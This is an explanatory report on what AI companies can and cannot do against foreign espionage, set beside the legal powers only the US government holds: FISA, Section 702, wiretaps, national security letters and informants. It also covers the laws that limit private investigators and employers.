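# What private AI companies can and cannot do in counterintelligence

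## Counterintelligence and what AI companies have built so far

Counterintelligence means finding out what foreign intelligence services are doing, and then stopping them, misleading them or keeping them out. In the United States it has mostly been the government's job, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads it domestically. Since about 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been hiring people to do some of this work. Foreign states have reason to want these companies' model weights (the files of numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a model on someone else's computers), their unpublished research and their employees' knowledge.

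There is no public count of how often foreign intelligence services target AI companies. The New York Times, drawing on court records and more than 20 interviews, concluded in December 2026 that the attempts have become more frequent and more aggressive. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news agency's summary of the investigation, reports that they come from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as from China. A member of Google's security team told the Times that suspected honey traps, approaches that use romance or sex, had nearly doubled in a year. This is one person's estimate, given without the underlying numbers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reported about 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025 in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, but its figures cover defence contractors and universities that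 hold government clearances, so they are a poor guide to AI companies.

### The five verbs in the American definition

American agencies take their definition of counterintelligence from *Executive Order 12333*, a presidential order that sets out what each US intelligence agency may do. It was first issued in 1981 and has since been amended. Section 3.5, in the Department of Defense's copy, defines counterintelligence as gathering information and taking action to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against espionage", other intelligence activities, sabotage or assassination. The definition covers these activities when they are carried out for a foreign power, organisation or person, or for international terrorists. The order applies to government agencies and gives companies no powers, so what a company can do under each of the five verbs depends on what it owns and on the rest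 of the law.

Protection is the only part of counterintelligence that a company can carry out in full, at least on its own property. The company decides who enters the building, who can open which file and what may leave the network, and no government agency will do this for it. The companies themselves have doubts about whether their protection is good enough to stop a determined state.

A company can often identify a suspicious act, but much less often the state behind it. It has its internal telemetry, the records that its own systems produce, such as logins, file transfers, badge swipes and camera footage. An investigator can learn from these that an engineer copied a thousand documents on a Sunday night, but rarely whom the engineer met on Monday or who paid. Agencies can investigate further through procedures that a company cannot invoke. Under the order, agencies may use electronic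 surveillance, physical surveillance, mail surveillance and searches without consent, within procedures that the Attorney General approves. For any technique that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must also find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

A company's security team can also only partly disrupt an intelligence operation. It can cut off an account, take back a laptop, dismiss the employee, warn colleagues and call the FBI. It cannot arrest anyone or expel a diplomat, so the intelligence officer (a professional employee of an intelligence service) who ran the operation can try another employee or company.

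AI companies can use deception on a small scale. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy, and an October 2024 entry includes plans for "honeypots", decoys placed only for intruders to access, including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so any access is a good sign of an intrusion, and the company may learn something about the intruder's methods. Governments can go much further, for example by feeding a foreign intelligence service false documents for months through someone it trusts. A company cannot lawfully run such an agent on its own behalf.

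That leaves "exploit", which a company cannot do in the sense that intelligence agencies use the word. Agencies exploit a foreign operation by letting it continue, or by taking it over, to learn what the other side wants to know, who directs the operation and how it pays its spies. A company that leaves a known spy in place only loses secrets, unless an agency has asked it to do so and is watching whoever receives them. A security team can study the tools from a break-in and write better detection rules, but that is a form of protection.

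### Cybersecurity, insider risk and commercial rivals

Much of what a company files under counterintelligence looks like other security work, and the same people often do both.

Cybersecurity defends systems against intruders, whoever they are. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum for OpenAI's employees and took details of the company's AI designs, but did not take them from the systems that hold and train its models. Closing the hole was a cybersecurity task, while working out whether a foreign state had sent the hacker was counterintelligence. OpenAI's executives settled that question themselves. They saw no link to a foreign government and did not go to the police. The episode appears in 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu about the companies' search for insider-threat specialists. OpenAI may well have been right, but a company's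 own evidence is weakest on the question of who was behind an attack.

Insider risk is the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, intentionally or not, whether or not a foreign state is involved. In October 2026, after a leak investigation, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three deny leaking anything. Their contact was a safety researcher outside the company, and the dispute involves no foreign intelligence service.

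Rivals also want AI companies' secrets, for commercial reasons. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's. DeepSeek had allegedly trained the model on output from ChatGPT, a technique called distillation. Afterwards, OpenAI sped up its efforts to tighten security, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). A rival can do this kind of copying without a spy, by sending questions to a public product and keeping the answers, so the defence is to watch for customers who do that on a large scale.

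Real cases can fall under several of these headings. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, was an insider, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, the American offence of stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign state. The Justice Department said he took more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit, IANS reported. The distinction between the headings matters most when a company decides what to do next. Dismissing an employee who leaked out of anger more or less ends the problem, but dismissing one directed by a foreign service ends only that operation and alerts the service that it needs another.

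### How an intelligence service recruits a person

Training courses usually divide the recruitment of an intelligence asset into five stages. An asset is a person who works for an intelligence service, knowingly or not, but is not one of its officers. In practice the stages overlap, and an impatient service may skip one.

| Stage | What the service does | What the person has done wrong by then |
|---|---|---|
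| Spotting | Looks for people with access to what it wants, for instance in conference programmes, lists of authors and professional networking sites | Nothing, and the person is unaware of it |
| Assessing | Finds out what the person can reach and what might move them: debt, a grievance, vanity, family abroad | Nothing |
| Developing | Builds a friendship, a romance or a business tie, often with small favours or paid, harmless tasks | Usually nothing, unless the employer requires staff to report such contacts or to clear outside work |
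| Recruiting | Asks for secret cooperation, outright or by degrees | Nothing if the person refuses; agreeing betrays the employer and may already be a crime |
| Handling | Sets tasks, arranges safe ways to communicate, pays, and keeps the person willing | Each handover of confidential material breaks the employment contract, and often the law |

In the first three stages, there is little or nothing for a monitoring system to detect. The employee has opened no forbidden file, and it is legal to have lunch with a new acquaintance or explain one's own published paper to an admirer. A company can adopt contact reporting, a rule or habit by which staff tell the security team about approaches from outsiders. If it is a rule, failing to report an odd approach becomes a breach, though a minor one. The greater benefit is that the company may hear about approaches it would otherwise miss.

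Google learned of a suspected approach by a spy in 2026 because an employee reported it. An engineer in its AI division told the Times that a woman had approached him in a New York gym and claimed to come from a small California town near the one where he grew up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He said it "felt off", and he reported her to Google's security team. He heard afterwards that she was most likely a spy. If so, somebody had already spotted him and researched his childhood, and she was somewhere between assessing and developing him. He had broken no rule, and nothing he had done on Google's systems would have raised an alarm. A company can typically establish only that someone was probably a spy.

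Many approaches now begin online. Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, said in a video that virtual recruitment has largely replaced the methods of spy films, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*. Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes how foreign services, chiefly China's, target former US officials who are looking for jobs. The services pose as consulting firms, research groups and recruiters, with fake websites, staged interviews and plausible offers of pay. This disguise suits the early stages well because people in job interviews volunteer what they have worked on and why they are unhappy where they are. Someone hired as a consultant to write a paid report may also reach the handling stage without knowing who the client is.

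### Hiring and former officials

The best-known figures on company programmes come from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Reuters compiled them, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeated them in mid-November. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 so far in 2026. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000.

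These numbers are small, and it is unclear which jobs they cover, because Ma does not give Revelio's rule for classifying a job as counterintelligence. A strict rule would count few people, since hardly anyone at an AI company works full time on countering foreign intelligence services, while a loose one would include a lot of ordinary security work. If Revelio applied the same rule each year, the rise within each company is probably real, though some of Anthropic's increase may only reflect its fast growth in every department. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because a difference in job titles could produce the gap.

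The job advertisements give a better idea of the work. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) noted that OpenAI was already looking for an insider risk investigator in May 2024. That job required three years' experience and paid $140,000 to $275,000, according to 虎嗅网. In late 2026 OpenAI was looking for a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. The investigator runs cases that may last months, using logs, forensic evidence, access records, public sources and interviews. The investigator also checks hardware and software suppliers, and contacts law enforcement when a case needs it. OpenAI lists counterintelligence among the skills for the job.

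Anthropic divides the work between two jobs, one focused on outside threats and the other on its own staff. Its threat intelligence engineer, paid $320,000 to $405,000, tracks hacking groups that target AI laboratories and cloud services, writes detection rules based on what is known about them, and exchanges information with other companies and with government. The insider risk investigator follows up technical alerts, handles cases from start to finish, conducts sensitive interviews and considers whether an outsider is trying to influence an employee. This last duty most closely resembles counterintelligence as an agency would understand it. Anthropic also expects the investigator to use Claude to speed up the work.

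People with long government careers hold more senior positions than these. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), according to Financial Times findings summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025. Its members include former CIA deputy director David Cohen, former NSA cybersecurity director Dave Luber and former senator Roy Blunt. Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff.

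Board members and advisers do not run investigations, and former officials lose their legal powers when they leave government. They do bring experience of how foreign services behave, and they know whom to call. Some of this hiring also has a commercial purpose. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush for former intelligence staff with the contracts that AI companies hope to win from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, at a time when their market valuations look shaky. A former agency head can help with both security and winning contracts, so an outsider can't easily tell why a company hired one.

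AI companies also have a limited pool of people to hire from. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the number of people with relevant experience. AI companies compete for them with other employers, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which was advertising for an intelligence officer in Taiwan.

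### Closed rooms and advice to staff

OpenAI began to close off parts of its work before most of this hiring. By mid-2025 it was developing projects under a practice it calls tenting, in which only people admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it with the team. Staff needed a fingerprint scan to enter sensitive laboratories. Internal systems had no internet connection by default, and some had no outside connection at all. These restrictions slowed people down. "You either had everything or nothing", one person told the Financial Times. More people later gained access to the particular things they needed.

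By November 2026, the tents also included restricted physical spaces. Constantin reported that OpenAI's offices have "tented spaces" behind turnstiles, with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Compartments like these limit how much any one recruit can steal, but they do less to stop people who are allowed in the room. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.

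Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also issued guidance in 2026 on how employees should behave outside the office. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. According to IANS, some companies discussed no longer sending single male employees to conferences abroad. That would be hard to defend to those employees, and it assumes that only single men are vulnerable.

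Executives are harder to advise. A recruiter of security staff told 虎嗅网 that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they please. A former head of security at ASML said that 90% of companies ignore the danger of someone getting close to an executive, though that figure can only be a guess.

### What Anthropic leaves outside its defences

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which attackers it does not promise to stop. Its safety policy applies a security standard called ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. At first, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covers. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This is a large change for counterintelligence, although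 Anthropic called it minor, because the standard no longer covers an employee recruited by a foreign service, even one who attempts the theft clumsily.

A company can leave an attacker out of its security standard and still defend against that attacker. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and its October 2024 plans included sweeps for listening devices and a rule that no one person can reach the model weights alone. These measures make a recruited employee's task harder, but Anthropic declines to promise that they would be enough.

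Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses, Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. The industry recommendations are far more demanding once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in key fields, including AI research. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that a catastrophe would not become significantly more likely through theft of its model weights, even by a top-tier state, or through malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

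Its reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one company held back alone, the least careful would set the pace. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a weaker reason not to promise protection against recruited employees, since better defences make a company's own weights safer whatever its rivals do. The more likely obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to provide such protection without expense or delays that a company couldn't bear. Anthropic's plans suggest this. They include "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, with two projects under way by April 2026, and an "eyes on everything" system, which would collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

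The policy suggests that the industry would need roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND to defend against states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders but not nation-states. That is an outsider's estimate, though it fits what Anthropic excludes.

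Anthropic is more direct about personnel risks in its stock-market filing of November 2026, where it says it expects more job applicants with false identities and warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. It is harder to judge how far the company's defences have come since the 2025 footnote, because the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which sets out its security goals, is redacted, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. Every full-time employee receives the full version, so a foreign intelligence service could read it by recruiting just one of them.

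## Powers that only the state has

If a foreign service recruited an AI company's employee, most of the evidence would be outside the company, in private messages, bank records or the files of another country's security service. American agencies can sometimes obtain all of these, but no single legal power covers them all. Each power has its own threshold, and some require a judge's approval while others require only a supervisor's.

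### Secret surveillance under FISA

The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) sets most of the rules for spying on people inside the United States. It lets the government intercept calls and messages, plant microphones and search homes in secret, whether or not it plans to prosecute anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024), an overview by Congress's non-partisan research staff, describes how the government applies for permission. The Attorney General or a senior deputy approves the application, and another senior official certifies that a "significant purpose" of the surveillance or search is to obtain foreign intelligence. The application then goes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose 11 federal judges normally hear only the government's side.

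The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, the phone, account or building in question. Foreign governments and the organisations they direct and control count as foreign powers. A private foreign company acting for itself doesn't, so if a commercial rival had recruited the employee, the FBI would need to use its criminal investigative powers instead.

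Who counts as an "agent" depends on immigration status, which matters at companies that hire internationally. In the usual spying case, citizens and green-card holders count only if they knowingly and secretly gather intelligence for a foreign power in a way that breaks, or may break, American criminal law. Anyone else can count if they act on behalf of a power that spies in the United States, in circumstances suggesting that they may take part in the spying. The FBI can therefore get an order against an engineer on a work visa with weaker evidence than it needs for a colleague with a green card, and the order can last up to a year instead of 90 days.

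These orders take a lot of paperwork. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start the surveillance at once, tell a judge, and file the application within seven days.

FISA also allows two lesser kinds of order that don't require probable cause. One records which numbers and addresses a person communicates with, but not what anyone says. The other compels transport carriers, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms to hand over records. To get this second order, the FBI needs specific facts supporting a belief that the records concern an agent of a foreign power, and the business may not reveal the order. With it, the FBI could find out that two people who claim never to have met stayed at the same hotel in Chicago.

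### Section 702 after its repeal

Individual court orders are harder to use against an intelligence officer who runs an asset from abroad. Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, was meant for such targets. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of American phone and internet companies. The court approved the programme's rules for a year at a time instead of approving each target. The agencies could not target an American or anyone on American soil, but they collected messages such people sent to a target. The FBI could search the collected messages for an American's name, with approval from a supervisor or a lawyer.

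Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it has continued. The surveillance court had renewed its approval in March, according to three unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026), and the repeal left existing orders in force until they run out. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) points out that the court can still enforce the government's instructions to phone and internet companies, and that the companies keep their protection from lawsuits. Some commentators had wondered whether the companies might now refuse to help.

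If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate FISA order, based on probable cause, for each target. That would be a serious loss for counterintelligence, because analysts often watch a foreign "consultant" to find out whether he works for an intelligence service, and they might not have enough evidence for an order. In November, supporters of Section 702 were trying to renew it before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision slips into 2027. Critics led by Senator Ron Wyden want major reforms, and one long-standing demand is a warrant requirement.

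The repeal also ended Section 704's requirement that the government get a court order, with some exceptions, before using collection outside the United States to target an American abroad. For new cases, the main remaining check appears to be the rule in Executive Order 12333 that the Attorney General must find probable cause.

### Criminal wiretaps and search warrants

Criminal investigators need evidence of a particular crime before they can listen to phone calls or conversations. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* lists the crimes that qualify, including espionage, theft of trade secrets, serious computer crime and breaches of export controls. The trade-secret offences matter most here because the traditional espionage laws mainly protect national defence information, which may not include a model's weights. A senior Justice Department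 official must approve each application. The rules are looser for emails and other electronic messages, where any federal felony qualifies and any government attorney can authorise the application.

To approve a criminal wiretap, the judge must find probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit the crime, and that the wiretap will pick up communications about it. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must also find that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. An order lasts up to 30 days, and a judge can renew it. The court normally has the target notified within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but it can postpone the notice. FISA targets usually don't find out unless the government uses the material against them. An agency that wants to watch a foreign operation for years will therefore prefer FISA, while a prosecutor may prefer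 a criminal wiretap because it is easier to defend in open court.

To get documents and devices, the FBI can ask a magistrate judge for a search warrant, which requires probable cause that the place or account to be searched contains evidence of a crime. The FBI also needs a warrant to get the contents of someone's email from the provider. Agents can prepare a straightforward warrant in a day or two.

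Government investigators can intercept an intruder's traffic on a company's network without a court order if the company consents and they collect nobody else's traffic.

### Records from banks and phone companies

Investigators often begin with records because the legal threshold for obtaining them is low. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an older guide to wiretapping law, traces this to two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s. The court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them or in the numbers they dial. It has since made an exception for mobile phone location history, which investigators generally need a warrant to obtain.

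The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain records without a judge's approval in advance. Several statutes authorise these letters, and the head of an FBI field office can sign one. The records need only be relevant to an authorised investigation into terrorism or foreign spying, and an investigation of an American can't be based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment. The FBI can obtain names, addresses, call records, bank records and some credit information this way, but not the content of messages. The letters usually come with a gag order, which the recipient can challenge in court.

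A grand jury subpoena can demand documents from almost any business in the country, including the AI company itself, and can summon people to testify. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious criminal charges, though in practice a prosecutor issues its subpoenas. The prosecutor doesn't need probable cause, and a court will rarely block a demand for documents that could reasonably help the investigation. But a subpoena requires a criminal investigation, and the recipient is generally free to talk about the subpoena, which may alert the suspect.

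### Surveillance teams, informants and double agents

FBI agents don't need a warrant to follow someone in public or watch a front door. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, they can do this even in an "assessment", the lowest level of inquiry, which requires an authorised purpose but no evidence of wrongdoing. They do need a warrant to put a tracker on a car. Physical surveillance can show whom a suspect meets and whether he takes odd routes to get there, but watching one careful person around the clock takes a large team.

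The FBI may not have that team to spare. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies* cites figures obtained by Senator Mark Warner showing that the bureau had reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement. Former agents said that counterintelligence specialists on China, Russia and Iran were regularly taking turns on immigration cases. The article was written when Tulsi Gabbard was Director of National Intelligence, so the share may have changed. The FBI had a similar problem in the 1990s, when headquarters sent agents to investigate a suspected theft of warhead designs at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and local supervisors pulled them away to work on gangs and fugitives.

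Informants are people who secretly give the FBI information, sometimes for money. The FBI doesn't need a court's approval to use them, but the Attorney General's guidelines require it to vet and register them, and riskier operations need approval from headquarters. An informant can record a conversation without a court order because federal law allows interception when one party consents.

A double agent pretends to work for a foreign service while working for its opponent. The opponent learns from the questions and instructions that the service sends the agent. The FBI runs such operations inside the United States and coordinates with the CIA when they extend abroad. Officials must decide which genuine information the agent may hand over, since a service that receives only worthless material soon becomes suspicious. The FBI can authorise an informant to do things that would otherwise be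 crimes.

A company can't give an employee legal protection for pretending to cooperate with a foreign intelligence officer. If it told an engineer to do this and pass on some real code, the engineer might breach export controls, or commit the crime of acting for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The FBI might also mistake the engineer for a real spy. The lawful way to do this is through an FBI operation that the employee agrees to join.

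### Borders, arrest and questioning

Customs officers at the border can search travellers and their luggage without a warrant or any suspicion. Customs and Border Protection lets officers look through a phone by hand on the same terms, but they need reasonable suspicion or a national security concern, and a supervisor's approval, before connecting equipment to copy or analyse its contents. Courts disagree about how far these phone searches may go. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California held that officers without a warrant may search a phone only for digital contraband, not for general evidence of a crime. Several of the leading AI companies are in California, so the ruling makes the border a less useful place to catch their employees.

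To arrest someone, the FBI needs probable cause that the person committed a crime. Agents usually get a warrant from a judge first, but they can arrest without one for a felony. An arrest stops the suspect from leaving the country and gives prosecutors leverage, since a defendant facing a long sentence may agree to explain everything in return for a shorter one. But it ends any chance of watching the operation in secret. Intelligence officers accredited as diplomats have immunity, so the government can only expel them.

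The FBI can't make a suspect talk. Agents can ask for an interview, but the suspect can refuse, walk away or call a lawyer. After an arrest, agents must explain the right to silence before they question the suspect. A suspect who knowingly lies to a federal agent about something that matters to the case commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That law doesn't cover lying to a corporate investigator, though an employer can dismiss someone who lies or won't answer.

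A grand jury can order a witness to testify, but the witness can refuse to give self-incriminating answers. Prosecutors can overcome the refusal with a court order granting immunity, and a witness who stays silent after that can be jailed for contempt. Prosecutors can't then use the testimony, or anything it leads to, against the witness, so immunity is useful for questioning a minor figure about a major one but a poor way to convict the main suspect. Britain goes further at its ports and airports, where a 2019 law lets officers question travellers, without needing any suspicion, about whether they are acting for a hostile state, and makes it an offence to refuse to answer.

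### Help from allied services

When a suspicious meeting takes place in another country, that country's security service may be the quickest source of information. American agencies can ask it for help under Executive Order 12333 without a judge's approval. The result depends on the relationship between the two services and on whether the other service cares about the case. It may already have a file on the consultant, or photographs of the meeting. American agencies may not ask anyone else, including an ally, to do what the order forbids them to do themselves.

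The country that shares intelligence usually controls who else may see it, which is one reason a company may be told that a contact is dangerous but not why. Getting evidence from another country for a trial normally requires a formal request between governments, which can take months or longer.

### Laws that stop companies copying these tools

The law mostly prevents a company from hiring former agents to do the same things privately. The Wiretap Act, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), applies to anyone who intentionally intercepts a communication or "procures any other person" to do so. It covers corporations as well as individuals, and violations carry up to five years in prison. Knowingly using the contents of an illegal interception is also a crime, so a company can't avoid the ban by buying a transcript from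 a private intelligence firm.

The exception for a conversation in which one party consents does apply to private people, unless they record it in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. But some states are stricter. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to the recording, so a security manager in San Francisco can't have a loyal employee secretly record such a conversation with the suspect.

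Companies also can't legally hack into other people's computers to investigate a theft, a practice known as hacking back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get information by intentionally accessing someone else's computer without authorisation. It exempts the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims. If a company traces stolen model weights to a rented server abroad and discovers the password, it still can't log in to see who else has been there. The server may belong to an innocent business that the thief has also hacked. A 2017 bill would have given companies a limited right to hack back, but Congress did not pass it.

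A company's investigators may also be tempted to lie to whoever holds the records. Pretending to be a federal officer to obtain something of value is a crime, so a former FBI agent who lets a hotel clerk believe he is still an agent risks prosecution. Other federal laws ban using false pretences to get a customer's records from a bank or phone company.

A real leak does not excuse a company that obtains phone records by deception. The standard example is Hewlett-Packard, which hired investigators in 2006 to find out which of its directors was leaking to the press. The investigators got the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them, a method called pretexting. The chair of the board lost her position, and the company paid $14.5 million to settle with California. Congress then passed a law specifically against pretexting for phone records, with penalties of up to ten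 years in prison.

A company can't compel outsiders to produce records without filing a lawsuit. Once it has sued a former employee for stealing trade secrets, it can subpoena documents from other people and firms. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order federal marshals to seize stolen material before the defendant hears about the suit. But a civil subpoena can't force an email provider to hand over the contents of messages, and the suspect usually learns from the lawsuit what the company knows.

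### What commercial data and private investigators can add

Private intelligence firms can lawfully learn a lot from public and purchased information. They can check who owns a consulting firm, whether it has real offices, clients and accounts, and whether its website appeared a month before it first messaged an employee. They can also interview former colleagues, monitor criminal forums for stolen passwords, and read foreign company registers in the original language. Some of this work is better than what an overworked government analyst would produce, and it can be ready in a week.

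Licensed investigators can also watch people in public places, within the laws on trespass and harassment. In California they can't put a tracker on an employee's car without the owner's consent. Data brokers may offer location records collected from phone apps, but a company should be wary of using these to follow its staff. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against brokers that sold sensitive location data without proper consent, and the records may be wrong or come from someone else's phone.

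These methods work least well in China, the country that worries AI companies most. In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that does background checks on businesses, and detained five local employees. A company that pays someone in China to investigate a suspected front for the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service, may get that person imprisoned.

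### An engineer and a paid consultant

A hypothetical engineer in California has a green card and access to confidential training code. Over the past year he has met three times abroad with a foreign "consultant" who pays him for advice on the AI industry and messages his personal phone. The delays in the table are rough estimates, not legal deadlines, and assume that someone is actively working on the case.

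| Fact to establish | Who can obtain it | Means | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and places of the trips | Company, in part | Business travel and leave records | Hours |
| | FBI | Border-crossing records; airline records through a FISA order or subpoena | Days to weeks |
| Files he opened or copied around each trip | Company | Internal telemetry | Hours to days, if the logs still exist |
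| Whether the consulting firm is genuine | Company or a private firm | Registers, website history, interviews | Days to two weeks |
| How often the two communicate | FBI | National security letter, subpoena or FISA order for contact records | Weeks |
| What the messages say | The engineer, if willing | Showing the phone | Minutes |
| | FBI | Search warrant or FISA order | Days for a simple warrant; weeks or months for FISA, unless it is an emergency |
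| Payments into his American account | FBI | National security letter or subpoena to the bank | Weeks |
| Payments in cash or to a foreign account | FBI, with foreign help | Allied service or formal legal request | Months, possibly never |
| What they said at the three meetings | The engineer, if willing | Interview | Hours, but hard to verify |
| | Allied service | Its own surveillance, if it was already watching | Days to months, often never |
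| Whether the consultant works for an intelligence service | US agencies | Existing files, Section 702 collection, informants, allied services | A day if they already know him; otherwise months or never |

The last row largely determines what kind of case this is, and the company cannot fill it in. A private firm might show that the consultancy is fake, but a commercial rival or an ordinary fraudster could be behind it. How quickly the agencies can fill in the row depends mostly on luck. If the consultant has approached other people under the same name, an analyst may recognise him immediately.

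The trips and payments alone probably wouldn't justify a FISA order against the engineer. Many engineers give paid advice, and doing so without permission may break his contract without making him a foreign agent. Because he has a green card, the FBI would need evidence that he is knowingly gathering intelligence for a foreign power. Internal telemetry could supply some of it. If it showed that he copied unreleased training code unrelated to his own work before each trip, the innocent explanation would be much weaker. National security letters require only relevance to an investigation, so the FBI could use them to request his call and bank records well before it had enough evidence for a wiretap.

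The messages may be difficult to get even with an order. If the engineer and the consultant use an end-to-end encrypted app, the provider can't read their messages, so agents would need the engineer's phone, an unencrypted backup or a way to monitor the phone secretly. The engineer could unlock it, but asking him to would reveal that he is under suspicion, and he could then warn the consultant.

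## What an employer may monitor, search and ask

The engineer's employer can read his work email without asking a judge. The Fourth Amendment, which is why the FBI needs warrants, restricts only the government and people acting for it. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company dismissed a manager, broke into his desk and safe, and passed his papers to the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let prosecutors keep the papers because no official had taken part in the search, but noted that the manager could sue whoever took them.

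California gives employees more protection, because its constitution contains a right to privacy that people can enforce against private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), a children's home had hidden a camera in an office that two women shared, hoping to catch someone who used a computer there at night to view pornography. The state's supreme court found that the camera intruded on the women's privacy but rejected their claim, because the home had a serious reason, chose one room and recorded only after hours. A company that filmed its researchers all day to see who looked unhappy would struggle to defend itself on those grounds.

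A signed policy makes most searches easier to defend. In 2002 a California appeal court let an insurance firm inspect a company computer that an executive kept at home, because he had agreed in writing that the firm could monitor his use of it. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and to get a signed or electronic acknowledgement.

### What the company's own records reveal

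An AI company's internal telemetry is usually more detailed than anything the FBI has at the start of a case, but each kind of record misses some activity.

| Record | What it may reveal about a foreign approach | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work email and calendar | A first message from a supposed recruiter, or an invitation to a conference with all expenses paid | Engineers get many real offers, and a careful contact soon moves to a personal phone |
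| Company chat | Money worries or grievances that a recruiter could use; questions about another team's project | People complain to colleagues, and researchers are curious |
| Login records | A sign-in from a country the employee never mentioned visiting | A private network service can make a laptop in Oakland appear to be in Singapore |
| File and code access | A burst of copying before a trip | A deadline or a change of project looks much the same |
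| Records from training computers | Someone copying complete model weights, or a large transfer to an unfamiliar address | Automated jobs copy weights all the time under employees' names |
| Printing, USB drives and uploads | Company documents going to a personal cloud account | A photograph of a screen leaves no trace |
| Questions to the company's internal AI model | Requests to summarise projects in which the employee has no role | New staff use the model to learn about the company |
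| Badge swipes and cameras | Visits at odd hours, or one person using another's badge | Some people work at night |
| Travel and expense claims | Trips that coincide with unusual copying | Private holidays don't appear |
| Contact reports and outside-work forms | The same consultancy approaching several employees | Staff report only what they choose to |

Most of these records are more useful for detecting theft than cultivation. The exceptions are email and contact reports, especially when used together. If one engineer reports a suspicious recruiter, the security team can search every company inbox for the same sender, and it may find a dozen colleagues who also got the message but saw nothing suspicious in it. The FBI would need legal process or the company's consent to run the same search.

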